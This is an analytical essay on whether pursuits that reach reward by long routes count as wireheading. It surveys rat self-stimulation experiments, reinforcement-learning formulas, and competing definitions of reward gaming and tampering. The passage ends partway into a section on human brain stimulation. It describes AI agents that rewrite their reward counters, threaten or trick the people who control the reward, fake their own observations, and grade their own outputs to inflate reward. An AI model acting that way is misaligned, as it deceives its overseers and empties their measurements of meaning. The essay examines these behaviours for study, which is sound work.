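# Whether indirect routes to reward count as wireheading in humans and reinforcement learning agents

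## What wireheading is, and the argument that every pursuit is a longer route to it

Wireheading means triggering a reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal exists to track. The standard example is a rat that presses a lever to send current into its own brain, but the word also covers a computer program that overwrites its own stored score. Most people who use the word consider wireheading a failure. Some have argued, though, that a scientific career or a friendship raises the same signal by a longer route, so the scientist and the rat differ only in efficiency. The argument gets much of its persuasiveness from the rat experiments, and popular accounts tend to exaggerate what the rats did.

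### The experiments of Olds and Milner

In 1953, James Olds, a psychologist new to brain research, was working at McGill University, where a graduate student named Peter Milner taught him to implant electrodes in rats. They were aiming for the midbrain reticular formation, which researchers connected with sleep. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds's inexperience led him to place the electrode in his first rat well forward of its target. He tested the rat on an open table top, pressing a button to deliver a quarter of a second of current (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). The rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock.

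Olds also wrote, in a 1956 magazine article reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, that he and his colleagues at first attributed this to curiosity. They changed their minds when they found they could steer the animal to almost any spot in its box by giving it a small shock for each step toward that spot. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. They stimulated it halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point, stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

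In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), the paper that made the discovery famous, Olds and Milner moved the test to a box with a lever that closed the circuit. On each day of testing, a rat had three hours with the current on and then half an hour with it off. They measured the share of 30-second periods in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's study notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, list the results for all fifteen rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, pressed in 75 to 92% of the periods with the current on and in 6 to 21% with it off. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum hardly pressed in either condition (6% and 3%). Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate never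 pressed with the current on but pressed in 21 to 31% of the periods once it was off, which suggests that the stimulation there was unpleasant. Olds and Milner wrote that the reward's control over the septal rats' behaviour was extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

The first rat in the lever box pressed about once every five seconds. Later animals went much faster. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gave hourly rates for different electrode positions, using a pedal in place of the lever:

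| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | up to about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | as low as about 200 |
| Any position, no current, after the first hour | about 5 or fewer |

Olds used a maze to test whether rats sought the stimulation or whether the current merely set off a repetitive movement in an animal shut in a small box. The rats learned where the stimulation was and went to get it. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, although they had received no current since the day before. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid between two levers, and those running for stimulation put up with more painful shocks to the feet than hungry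 rats running for food. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as 24 hours' hunger.

Two less famous results in the same article matter more for the argument about scientists. At some electrode positions, hungry rats pressed faster than full ones. A castrated male with an electrode in the caudate nucleus stopped pressing as his hormone levels fell, and started again after an injection of testosterone. Olds inferred that the current was exciting cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex. If he was right, the electrode directly stimulated the same machinery that a meal reaches through the mouth and stomach. How far that machinery is a single system, in rats or in the human patients whom later researchers stimulated, is a separate question.

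### Whether the rats starved

The early experiments support a weaker claim than the usual story, repeated on the introductory site AISafety.info, that some of the rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Olds's continuous tests ran for 24 or 48 hours. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down. One of these pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it was limited to an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in a whole day when it had all day. Olds interpreted this as real satiation.

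In a much longer experiment, reported in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave a single rat constant access to brain stimulation for twenty days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or roughly 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the session. But no rat can live for twenty days without water, so it must have been drinking, and presumably eating, between bouts at the lever.

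The starvation claim most likely comes from a different kind of experiment, in which food and stimulation compete. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how hungry rats pressed a bar for food when they could also get stimulation. In experiments of this type, both rewards are available together for a limited time each day, and rats have passed up food to the point of starvation. The schedule explains much of this result, because a rat that spends the session on stimulation misses its only meal. The popular claim therefore has some basis, but these experiments are little evidence of what a rat would do if it had both stimulation and plenty of food available all day.

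The correction matters for the comparison with people. A rat that presses the lever for most of the day, but still sleeps and eats enough to stay alive before going back to it, looks uncomfortably like someone with an absorbing job, such as a scientist, whereas a rat that abandons everything and dies does not.

### From science fiction to AI research

The word comes from Larry Niven's fiction. His 1969 novella "Death by Ecstasy" and later stories use it for people who have a wire in the pleasure centre of the brain, most of whom die because they neglect everything else. The stories also mention rats that pressed a lever until they died, which may be one reason that version of the rat story is so widespread. AI researchers borrowed the term for systems that tamper with their own reward. AISafety.info describes an agent with a counter in its head that shows how satisfied it is. On its definition,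 the agent is wireheaded if something turns the counter up directly while the agent's goals remain unachieved. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the site Reducing Suffering, defines wireheading more briefly as faking reward signals. These definitions classify some cases differently, including the ones in dispute here.

### Reward as a number

In AI, wireheading is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Four quantities matter most here.

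*Reward* is the number that the program receives at each step. If the program is in situation $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $R$ is a rule that the programmer usually writes.

The *discounted return* adds up the rewards from now on, giving less weight to the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. Tomasik uses the same kind of sum to define the utility of a purely self-interested animal.

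The program cannot see the future, so it keeps an estimate of the return that it can expect from each situation. This estimate is the *value function*:

$$V(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The *prediction error* is the gap between what the program expected and what it now has reason to expect:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Learning moves the old estimate a little way in the direction of the error. Suppose a program in a maze is at a junction whose value it estimates at 5. It turns left, receives a reward of 2 and enters a corridor whose value it estimates at 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $2 + 5.4 - 5 = 2.4$. If the program corrects its estimates by a tenth of each error, the estimated value of the junction rises from 5 to 5.24. If the reward and the discounted value of the corridor had added up to 5, the error would have been zero and the estimate would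 not have changed.

Only 2 of that total was reward the program received; the other 5.4 came from its estimate of the corridor's value. Such estimates make long routes possible. Value spreads backwards from the reward to the step before it, then to the step before that, until the program will take a hundred unrewarded steps to reach a rewarded one. Tomasik describes the animal version as chains of reinforcement, in which a creature learns to avoid the conditions that lead to the conditions that lead to harm. Someone who accepts the indirect-route argument would see a doctorate in much the same way, as a long series of steps taken for the reward at the end.

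None of this implies any feeling. Reward in a program is a number, and even its sign can be arbitrary. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how possible courses of action rank, so a program that receives only negative rewards can act just like one that receives only positive ones. Olds was more cautious about feeling in his rat experiments than their reputation suggests. He counted 200 or more presses an hour as reward and did not measure what the rat felt. The interpretation of reward as pleasure came from the psychology of the day, in which, as Norgren notes, reinforcement was synonymous with reward and reward meant pleasure.

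The rat and the program both have a *reward signal*, which is the quantity inside a brain or learning program that strengthens or weakens behaviour, whether or not anything feels it. A *direct route* increases the signal by acting on the signal itself or on its inputs, for example by stimulating the brain with an electrode or editing the memory that holds a program's reward. An *indirect route* increases it by changing something else in the world, for example by finishing a book or raising a child.

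### The argument in four premises

In these terms, the indirect-route argument runs as follows.

1. An agent learns every pursuit, and keeps it up, through the pursuit's effect on the agent's reward signal.
2. What keeps a pursuit going is what the agent ultimately seeks in it.
3. Seeking one's own reward signal is wireheading, however long the route.
4. A pursuit is worth only the reward it yields.

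Suppose a biologist has spent twenty years studying malaria. By premise 1, she would never have taken up the work, or would have dropped it long ago, if the successes, the praise and the pleasure of a clean result had not kept raising her reward signal. By premise 2, she is ultimately pursuing that signal, even if she says otherwise. By premise 3, that makes her a wirehead. The same argument applies to a parent, a friend or a monk, because none of its steps depends on malaria.

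Classifying the biologist's work as wireheading requires only the first three premises, and they don't settle what her work is worth. Someone could accept every step so far and reply that her work is still valuable because it cures malaria. The argument needs premise 4 to conclude that her career is no better than an hour at the lever, or is better only because it produces more reward. Premise 4 even implies that she chose badly, because her work is a slow and unreliable way to get reward that a wire would produce at once.

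Premise 4 does not depend on the other three. If a pursuit is worth only the reward it yields, then two pursuits that yield the same reward are worth the same, even if people sincerely wanted truth or company for its own sake. The first three premises make premise 4 more persuasive, because once someone believes that nobody has ever sought anything except reward, it becomes hard to see what else could be worth having. But moving from what people seek to what is worth seeking requires a separate argument.

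The premises also differ in the kind of support they could have. Premise 1 is a claim about how brains and learning programs work, so evidence could confirm or refute it. Premise 3 is largely a decision about how to use the word "wireheading". It drops half of the ordinary meaning, which is failing to achieve what the signal tracks, because it applies the word to the biologist, who may well achieve it.

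Premise 2 is probably the easiest to overlook. It treats what keeps a pursuit going as the aim of that pursuit, but the two often differ. A nurse may resign the week the hospital stops paying her, but that does not mean wages are her aim when she cares for a patient. A defender of the argument will say that the reward signal is more fundamental than a wage, because it also shaped whatever else the nurse cares about. That is a fair reply if premise 1 is true, though shaping a desire is still not obviously the same as being its object.

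### Who has pressed the thought

The four premises are a reconstruction of the argument. People who have come close to making it tend to assert one or two of them and leave the rest implicit. Olds connected his results with hedonism. The leading theory of his time held that pain and deprivation push an animal into action and that reward is only relief. He thought his maps of the brain, which showed separate places for reward and punishment, gave a physiological basis for the older view that pleasure also drives behaviour. That gives some support to premise 1, but he did not claim that rats or humans seek only pleasure.

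A looser version of the argument has circulated online. Tomasik reports a friend's remark that society is drifting towards wireheading, with its junk food, video games, spiritual devotion and sex with birth control, and he agrees that many human values are now "like wireheading". Others have made the same point about diet soda. These examples rely on an evolutionary standard, under which pleasures count as wireheading if they no longer help people survive or leave descendants. Sex with contraception meets that standard, but raising a child does not. The indirect-route argument counts raising a child as wireheading too, because its standard is the parent's own reward signal rather than the survival of the parent's genes.

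Tomasik's essay contains a model that conflicts with the stronger argument. He suggests that evolution has left many animals with a utility function that includes more than their own happiness. In his example for a human, one's own happiness has a weight of 1, that of each child and of a brother 0.5, a spouse's 0.3 and a best friend's 0.1. Only the first term is a sum of one's own rewards. An agent with this utility function would give up some of its own reward for a large enough gain to its child, which an agent that ultimately sought only its own reward signal would never do. Tomasik invented the weights for illustration, so the model shows that such an agent is coherent, but not whether people are like that.

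In an online discussion of how to define wireheading, the philosopher David Pearce, who has long argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, came closest to arguing that every pursuit is a longer route to it. Another participant had proposed the term "utility counterfeiting" for cases in which an agent gets the reward signal without the good it is supposed to indicate. Pearce objected that the term prejudged the question. He suggested that evolution has always worked by producing ever more sophisticated counterfeits, and that this is why wealth, power and status seem valuable in themselves. People like to think that they value their friends for who they are, he added, but a mechanistic explanation "might suggest otherwise", and perhaps friends matter to us because they trigger the release of the brain's own opioids.

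Pearce called this wording provocative, and he hedged the part about friends. His remark gives the kind of mechanism that premise 1 requires, and he then invites the reader to take the step in premise 2. The argument is usually used to lower the standing of friendship, but Pearce wanted to raise that of artificial bliss. He compared such bliss with neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves and warns the sufferer of nothing. Nobody thinks this pain is less bad, or less real, because it has no signalling function, so he asked why pleasure without a function should be any less good.

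The comparison is a good one, and it shows that an experience can matter whether or not it tracks anything. But premise 4 is the stronger claim that nothing except the reward matters. A person can agree with Pearce about the pain, grant that electrode bliss has some value, and still think that a friend is worth more than the opioids.

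## Competing definitions of wireheading and their verdicts on indirect routes

Premise 3 of the indirect-route argument holds that seeking one's own reward signal is wireheading, however long the route. Whether that is true depends on the definition of wireheading, and the people who use the word most have not settled on one. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has debated wireheading for years, gives two senses. In the narrow sense, wireheading is artificially stimulating a brain to produce pleasure. In the wider sense, it is any method that directly maximises a good feeling but fails to realise what people value. The malaria biologist fits neither sense, because she has no electrode and may well achieve what she values, so a defender of premise 3 needs another definition.

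### A gap between true and substitute utility

Anja, a LessWrong contributor, proposed a more exact definition because she suspected that people on the forum were arguing without a shared idea of what "wireheading" meant. In her account, an agent models the effects of its possible actions and performs the one that scores highest on some evaluation procedure. Its *true utility* is calculated from the actual state of the world. But the agent has limited computing power and only a model of the world, so in practice it relies on a *substitute utility*, which is calculated from that model, is easier to compute and usually agrees with the true one. She defines an agent as wireheaded if it systematically exploits a discrepancy between the two utilities, and as wireheading itself if it deliberately creates or seeks out such discrepancies.

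In symbols, let $w$ be the actual world, $m$ the agent's model of it, $U$ the true utility and $\hat{U}$ the substitute, with both on the same scale. The agent is wireheaded if it makes a habit of exploiting situations in which

$$\hat{U}(m) > U(w)$$

Suppose the biologist's true utility is the number of malaria deaths she prevents, and her substitute is the satisfaction she gets from a good result. If the result is sound and leads to a working drug, the two agree and she has exploited nothing. If she repeats an assay until it happens to favour her hypothesis, her satisfaction goes up but no drug results. That is wireheading on Anja's definition, even though repeating assays is slow. Some indirect routes therefore qualify because they fail to deliver what the satisfaction is supposed to indicate, but premise 3 requires successful routes to qualify as well.

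The main complaint about this definition is that it is too broad. Anja herself wondered whether confirmation bias and rationalisation might be weak forms of wireheading. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that it would include almost every "Goodhart curse", in which someone optimises a stand-in for a goal so hard that it no longer matches the goal. He agrees that all wireheading is a Goodhart curse, but he thinks many other failures are too.

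### Barometers, domes and carbon dioxide

Armstrong's own definition, in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), is relative to a goal, G. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure G, and the channel no longer measures G afterwards. "Narrow" means that the channel is much smaller than what it measures.

His test case is an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for increasing air pressure. He considers it clearly wireheading if the AI does any of these things:

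- rewrites its internal reward counter;
- modifies the wire that leads into the counter;
- threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire;
- takes over all the world's barometers and sets them to a high reading;
- builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.

The AI could also raise the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This would be terrible for anyone who wanted better weather, but Armstrong doesn't classify it as wireheading. The AI would be changing the atmosphere itself, on the same scale as its intended goal, and the barometers would still be measuring correctly.

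A single dome around the whole planet would not be wireheading, for the same reason as the carbon dioxide. If the small domes grow until they merge, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear non-case, so Armstrong concludes that ambiguous cases must exist. One commenter disagreed, arguing that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes, since an agent that cares about readings would build small ones and an agent that cares about pressure would build one large one. That may be true of perfect optimisers, but an agent that ran out of material halfway would still have built medium-sized domes, which would be hard to classify.

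These cases partly support premise 3, because they vary so much in how long they take. Rewriting a counter might take a millisecond. Building a dome around every barometer on Earth could take decades and a large workforce, but it is still wireheading, so a route's length doesn't exempt it. The domes are a direct route, however slow, because they act on the inputs to the reward signal. The distinction depends on whether the effort goes into the instruments or into the thing they measure. The biologist's reward signal may be a narrow measurement channel in her brain, but she doesn't manipulate it. She finds a way to kill the parasite, and the signal responds to her success as it is meant to.

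Armstrong doesn't usually consider a school that teaches to the test to be wireheading. The school is optimising a proxy, but a teacher would drill students and have them memorise facts anyway. The same is largely true of a scientist who cares too much about citations but gets them mostly by doing research. Armstrong also discusses a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles and hitting the same targets for points, without finishing the course. He thinks this is probably not wireheading either, since hitting targets is a large part of the game. Similar behaviour in SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect the running of an entire city, would be much closer to wireheading. By this reasoning, a person could wirehead through work if the work had been reduced to keeping one number high. A researcher who splits a single result into ten papers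 has moved some way towards this.

### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

Everitt and Hutter (2019) use different terms in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They start from reward hacking, in which an agent obtains reward without doing its task. They call it *reward gaming* if the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and *reward tampering* if the agent modifies that process. An agent can tamper with the reward function, with the feedback that people give to train the function, or with the function's input, for instance by gluing a picture in front of its own camera. A tampering agent changes its objective to match reality, whereas agents normally do the opposite.

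They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$. But two tiles on the grid switch these values between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on them. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$, but the agent receives 3 if both values are 1. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both to 1 and then collecting everything. It still brings in the diamonds, so an agent can tamper with its reward without giving up on the task.

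*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes experiments in which the optimal policy similarly combined wireheading with finishing the task. The agents had three internal needs, received reward for relieving them, and could press a button that reset all three. Metoyer calls pressing the button wireheading, and classes repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again, which also relieved a need, as "farming", a form of gaming. Each need started at 0.5, and the agent's total drive was the sum of the squares of its needs, or 0.75. The reward was the fall in drive, so over an episode it added up to the starting drive minus the final drive. An agent that never finished the task could therefore earn at most 0.75, while one that pressed the button once or twice and also finished could earn at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked. The trained agents mostly failed to find this policy,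 solving the main task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. Every press is tampering in Everitt and Hutter's terms, but under Armstrong's definition an agent is wireheading only if it presses the button instead of doing its task.

Neither gaming nor tampering describes what the biologist does. Everitt and Hutter draw diagrams of the causal paths from an agent's actions to its reward, and the path they want the agent to use goes through the state of the world. That is the indirect route. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, write this into the definition. If an agent takes action $a$, the world moves to state $s'$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ on which its reward depends, then the action is "task-focused" when

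$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s')$$

where $O$ gives the probability of each observation. In words, the action affects what the agent observes only by changing the world. An agent wireheads when it exploits an action that doesn't meet this condition.

In their experiment, language models wrote answers and then graded them. When the grade also served as the reward, one model's reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when the same model's reward came from an external score. Researchers want the word "wireheading" to pick out this kind of divergence, and the word would be useless to them if it also covered honest summarising. Still, Africa and Ting exclude indirect routes by stipulation, so a defender of premise 3 can decline their definition. The formula also does not show that the biologist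 and the rat want different things.

### The delusion box

The agents so far tamper with one part of their reward process. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent that could falsify everything it observed. They imagined a *delusion box* that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. If the environment sends out the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

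$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent writes itself. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would rewrite it.

A reinforcement learning agent would, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set that part to the maximum of 1. Let $P$ be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that the box exists, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

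$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will have switched by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 by the time it is 91% sure.

An agent that seeks a fixed goal would also use the box, because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of observations, which the box lets it fake. An agent that seeks to predict its observations would use the box to make them trivially predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau mostly present these claims as arguments, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, noted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that they fall short of complete proofs.

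Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), describes the delusion box as a precise analogue, for agents that learn from reward, of the rat's electrode. To avoid the problem, Hibbard proposed that an agent calculate its utility from its model of the world instead of from its raw observations. Such an agent gains nothing by faking an observation if its model represents the observation as fake. Hibbard thought his own motives worked this way. He wrote that he did not become a methamphetamine addict because he could predict from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he cares about those now.

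This is a reasonable account of why someone might refuse a drug that would raise their reward signal, but the design is not a complete safeguard. Everitt and Hutter's earlier paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), showed that some utility functions defined over the state of the world assign high utility to self-delusion itself. An agent that values being deluded achieves its goal by entering the box.

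### Whose goal decides

Ring and Orseau write of an agent in the box: "From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job." The designer would disagree. *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates this kind of disagreement with an AI whose reward depends entirely on a button, which a human tester presses if the AI seems to be behaving well. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading if the owners want the AI to behave well. If the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the owners just want the button pressed so that he will go away, the AI has done what they wanted. The software and behaviour are the same in both versions, and only the owners' goal differs. Armstrong calls maximising a proxy "efficiency" when the proxy is the true goal.

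DeepMind (2020) draws a similar distinction for agents that exploit loopholes in their reward. This behaviour is valid if the aim is to design an algorithm that earns high reward, but a problem if the aim is to design a reward that captures what people want. Everitt and Hutter reach the same point formally, noting that nobody can identify tampering from an ordinary mathematical description of an environment unless someone also specifies which part is the reward function and how the designer intended the agent to behave.

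For humans, the relevant goal could come from at least three sources. One is evolution, the standard behind the comparison of wireheading with junk food and birth control. Evolution has a "goal" only in the sense that natural selection favoured brains whose reward signals led to surviving descendants. Econlib (2010) quotes Robert Wright's suggestion that selection designed people to love sex and then to love the resulting children, and that this design faltered only when contraceptives arrived. An essay in Discover lists contraception, vows of celibacy and the adoption of unrelated children as evidence that people do not try to maximise the spread of their genes. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, creatures with that aim would not bother with sex that involved birth control, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets threatened survival or reproduction. People are not like this,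 so using evolution as the standard means judging them by a goal they don't have.

Another source is a designer. People, unlike programs, don't have one, but we can imagine a designer who wanted them to be healthy, well informed and good to one another.

The remaining source is the agent's own goals, which Hibbard used to explain his refusal of methamphetamine. This standard can be hard to apply to heroin addiction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats substance addiction as a common human form of wireheading, according to *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). But a commenter on Armstrong's inspector post argued that an addict may knowingly choose to feel good because that is what the addict wants, and that this looks like wireheading only from outside. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts at other moments would prefer not to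 take the drug. He added that he had read the news without wanting to before, during or after. A person can have several goals at once, so the verdict may depend on which of them counts as the person's own.

The table below applies these three standards to six cases, using Everitt and Hutter's terms. Anja's definition of wireheading includes both gaming and tampering. Armstrong's definition, roughly, includes only tampering that takes the place of the goal.

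| Case | Evolution: surviving descendants | Imagined designer: healthy, well-informed, kind people | The agent's own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Tampering | Tampering | Tampering, unless the agent wants nothing but the stimulation |
| Heroin | Tampering | Tampering | Tampering for a user who wants to stop; neither for one who wants only the high |
| Sex with contraception | Gaming | Neither | Neither, if the couple want sex and not a child |
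| Video game | Gaming, or tampering if it fools the senses | Neither, unless it crowds out health and other people | Neither, if the player wants to play; gaming, if the player wants real achievements and settles for the game's |
| Scientific work | Neither if it helps support a family; gaming if it replaces having one | Neither | Neither if the work is honest; tampering if the scientist fakes results to win approval |
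| Raising a child | Neither for one's own child; gaming for an unrelated adopted child | Neither | Neither |

Some of these entries are debatable, and the video game is probably the hardest to classify. Everitt and Hutter list virtual reality as a real case of people tampering with the inputs to their own reward functions, since part of its purpose is to make the user's surroundings seem more interesting than they are. A video game such as chess on a phone doesn't create that illusion.

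Premise 3 requires all six cases to be wireheading, but no column classifies them all that way. Evolution's standard comes closest, because it counts contraception and some scientific careers as wireheading. However, it also counts raising an adopted child as wireheading, but not raising a biological one. Hardly anyone who calls parenthood a form of wireheading means only adoptive parenthood.

### A dilemma for premise 3

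The table leaves out one possible goal, the reward signal itself, which according to premise 2 is what everyone ultimately seeks. Using this goal would not help a defender of the argument, because it would exclude all six cases from the definition. If the biologist's true goal is to raise her reward signal, the signal is no longer a proxy, so there is no gap between true and substitute utility for her to exploit. The electrode would be an efficient way to achieve her goal and her career an inefficient way, but neither would be wireheading. This is Armstrong's inspector example with the biologist's own brain in place of the button.

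Suppose instead that her goal is to reduce deaths from malaria. Using the electrode is now wireheading, because it raises the signal and saves nobody. If her research reduces deaths, it isn't wireheading, because she has achieved the goal that the signal was supposed to track. If she works honestly and her drug fails in trials, she has failed to achieve her goal but hasn't manipulated anything.

The same reasoning applies to any goal, including evolution's or a designer's. Success means raising the reward signal if that signal is the goal, or achieving whatever else the goal is. An indirect route that succeeds is not wireheading in either case. An agent can combine tampering with achieving its goal, as Metoyer's optimal policy does when it presses a button to reset its needs and then finishes the task, but only the button presses are tampering. Premises 2 and 3 therefore work against each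 other, because the more completely people seek their own reward signal, the less they betray any other goal by seeking it.

A defender might respond by defining wireheading by motive. In the discussion of Armstrong's inspector post, one commenter explained the term as doing something for a measurement or reward rather than to achieve a real goal. On that definition, a biologist who works only for the satisfaction is a wirehead even if she eradicates malaria. This is probably the closest anyone in these discussions comes to premise 3. But the definition still contrasts the reward with a "real goal", and if premise 2 is true, the biologist has no other ultimate goal for the reward to displace. The real goal would have to be someone else's, perhaps that of the foundation funding her research, and her work achieved that goal. The definition would also apply to a program that collects diamonds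 exactly as its designer intended, because the program selects its actions by expected reward, so AI researchers could no longer use the word to make the distinction they introduced it for. Whether trained programs actually pursue reward in this sense is a separate dispute.

### Dropping the word

A proponent's best reply is to concede that the biologist is not a wirehead but insist that she ultimately wants the same thing as the rat and has found a slower way to get it. No definition of wireheading can refute this, because it is a claim about her motives.

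The concession weakens the argument somewhat. Most people use "wireheading" as a criticism, based on cases in which something of value was left undone, such as a rat that never reaches its food or a bad summary. A proponent who gives up the word can't apply that criticism to the biologist, whose work may have left nothing undone. If reward is all she wants, her only mistake is not using the electrode, and the proponent has to explain why so many people say they would refuse a life of artificial pleasure.

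The rest of the argument now depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. The comparison with an addict no longer makes premise 2 seem obvious, and most people's dislike of the electrode doesn't support premise 4. Nobody doubts that reward affects learning, but premise 1 refers to "the agent's reward signal" in the singular. It therefore assumes that food, praise and a clean laboratory result all raise the same signal in a brain, and that the rat's electrode raised that signal too.

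## What "the same reward" refers to in the brain

Premise 1 of the indirect-route argument holds that an agent learns and maintains every pursuit through that pursuit's effect on the agent's reward signal. In a program, the reward is one number that the programmer can print, but in a brain, neuroscientists have to look for it. They have found several processes that strengthen behaviour, and drugs, injuries and electrodes can change one of them without changing another. So if someone claims that a rat pressing a lever and a biologist working at her bench get the same reward, it is fair to ask which process they mean.

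### Liking, wanting and learning

*Affective neuroscience of pleasure* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2008) divides reward into three components: *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives; *wanting*, the motivation to get it; and *learning*, the associations and predictions that past rewards leave behind. Liking and wanting each have a conscious form and a more basic form that a person may not notice. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the basic form of wanting *incentive salience*. It makes a cue for a reward attractive and hard to ignore, as when the smell of food makes someone suddenly hungry.

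Animals can't report pleasure, so Berridge's group films their faces. Rats, monkeys and human babies stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In the *taste reactivity test*, a tube delivers a solution into a rat's mouth and the researchers count these reactions frame by frame. The rat doesn't have to approach the solution or work for it, so the count should reflect liking rather than wanting.

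By this measure, only a few small areas of the brain can increase liking. One of these *hedonic hotspots* is in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain that appears in almost every account of reward. In rats, the hotspot is about one cubic millimetre. Injecting an opioid-like drug anywhere in the surrounding region makes a rat want more food, but the rat shows more liking for sugar only when the drug is injected into the hotspot.

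Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot just below the accumbens. Each of three drugs injected there increased rats' liking for a weak sugar solution. None did so when injected slightly further to the side, where one of them reduced liking. The drugs strengthened the rats' pleasure in the sugar but produced no signs of liking before it arrived, which differs from the popular picture of a pleasure centre that a wire can switch on.

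Dopamine seems to have little effect on liking, though popular writing often treats it as the pleasure chemical. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence and tested rats after destroying almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. Such rats will starve next to a bowl of food unless someone feeds them, yet they still show the normal signs of liking a sweet taste. Conversely, Berridge and Valenstein found in 1991 that stimulating rats' brains with electrodes made them eat voraciously but did not make them like the food any more.

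Learning is also separable from liking and wanting. Berridge and Kringelbach cite experiments in which mice that could not make dopamine still learned some things about rewards normally.

Reward can also change what people do without their feeling anything. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes cocaine users who chose cocaine infusions over salt water even though the dose was too low to feel. In another experiment, researchers showed thirsty people happy faces too briefly to be noticed. These people then poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and were willing to pay more for it than people who were shown neutral faces, but their reported mood did not change.

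Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), argues that liking and wanting are normally two aspects of one system, in which an animal wants a goal because of the value it will have once reached. Hunger increases both. He is probably right about most meals, and the clearest separations come from drugs, lesions and electrodes. But the indirect-route argument compares ordinary life with electrode stimulation, so it depends on the kind of case in which liking and wanting are most likely to separate.

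### Two patients who stimulated themselves

In 1970, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, experimented on a 24-year-old man whom he called patient B-19. The man had epilepsy and a history of depression, and he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath wanted to make him heterosexual, at a time when American psychiatry still listed homosexuality as a disorder. He implanted electrodes in several regions of the man's brain and, for limited periods, let him stimulate those regions himself by pressing buttons on a device.

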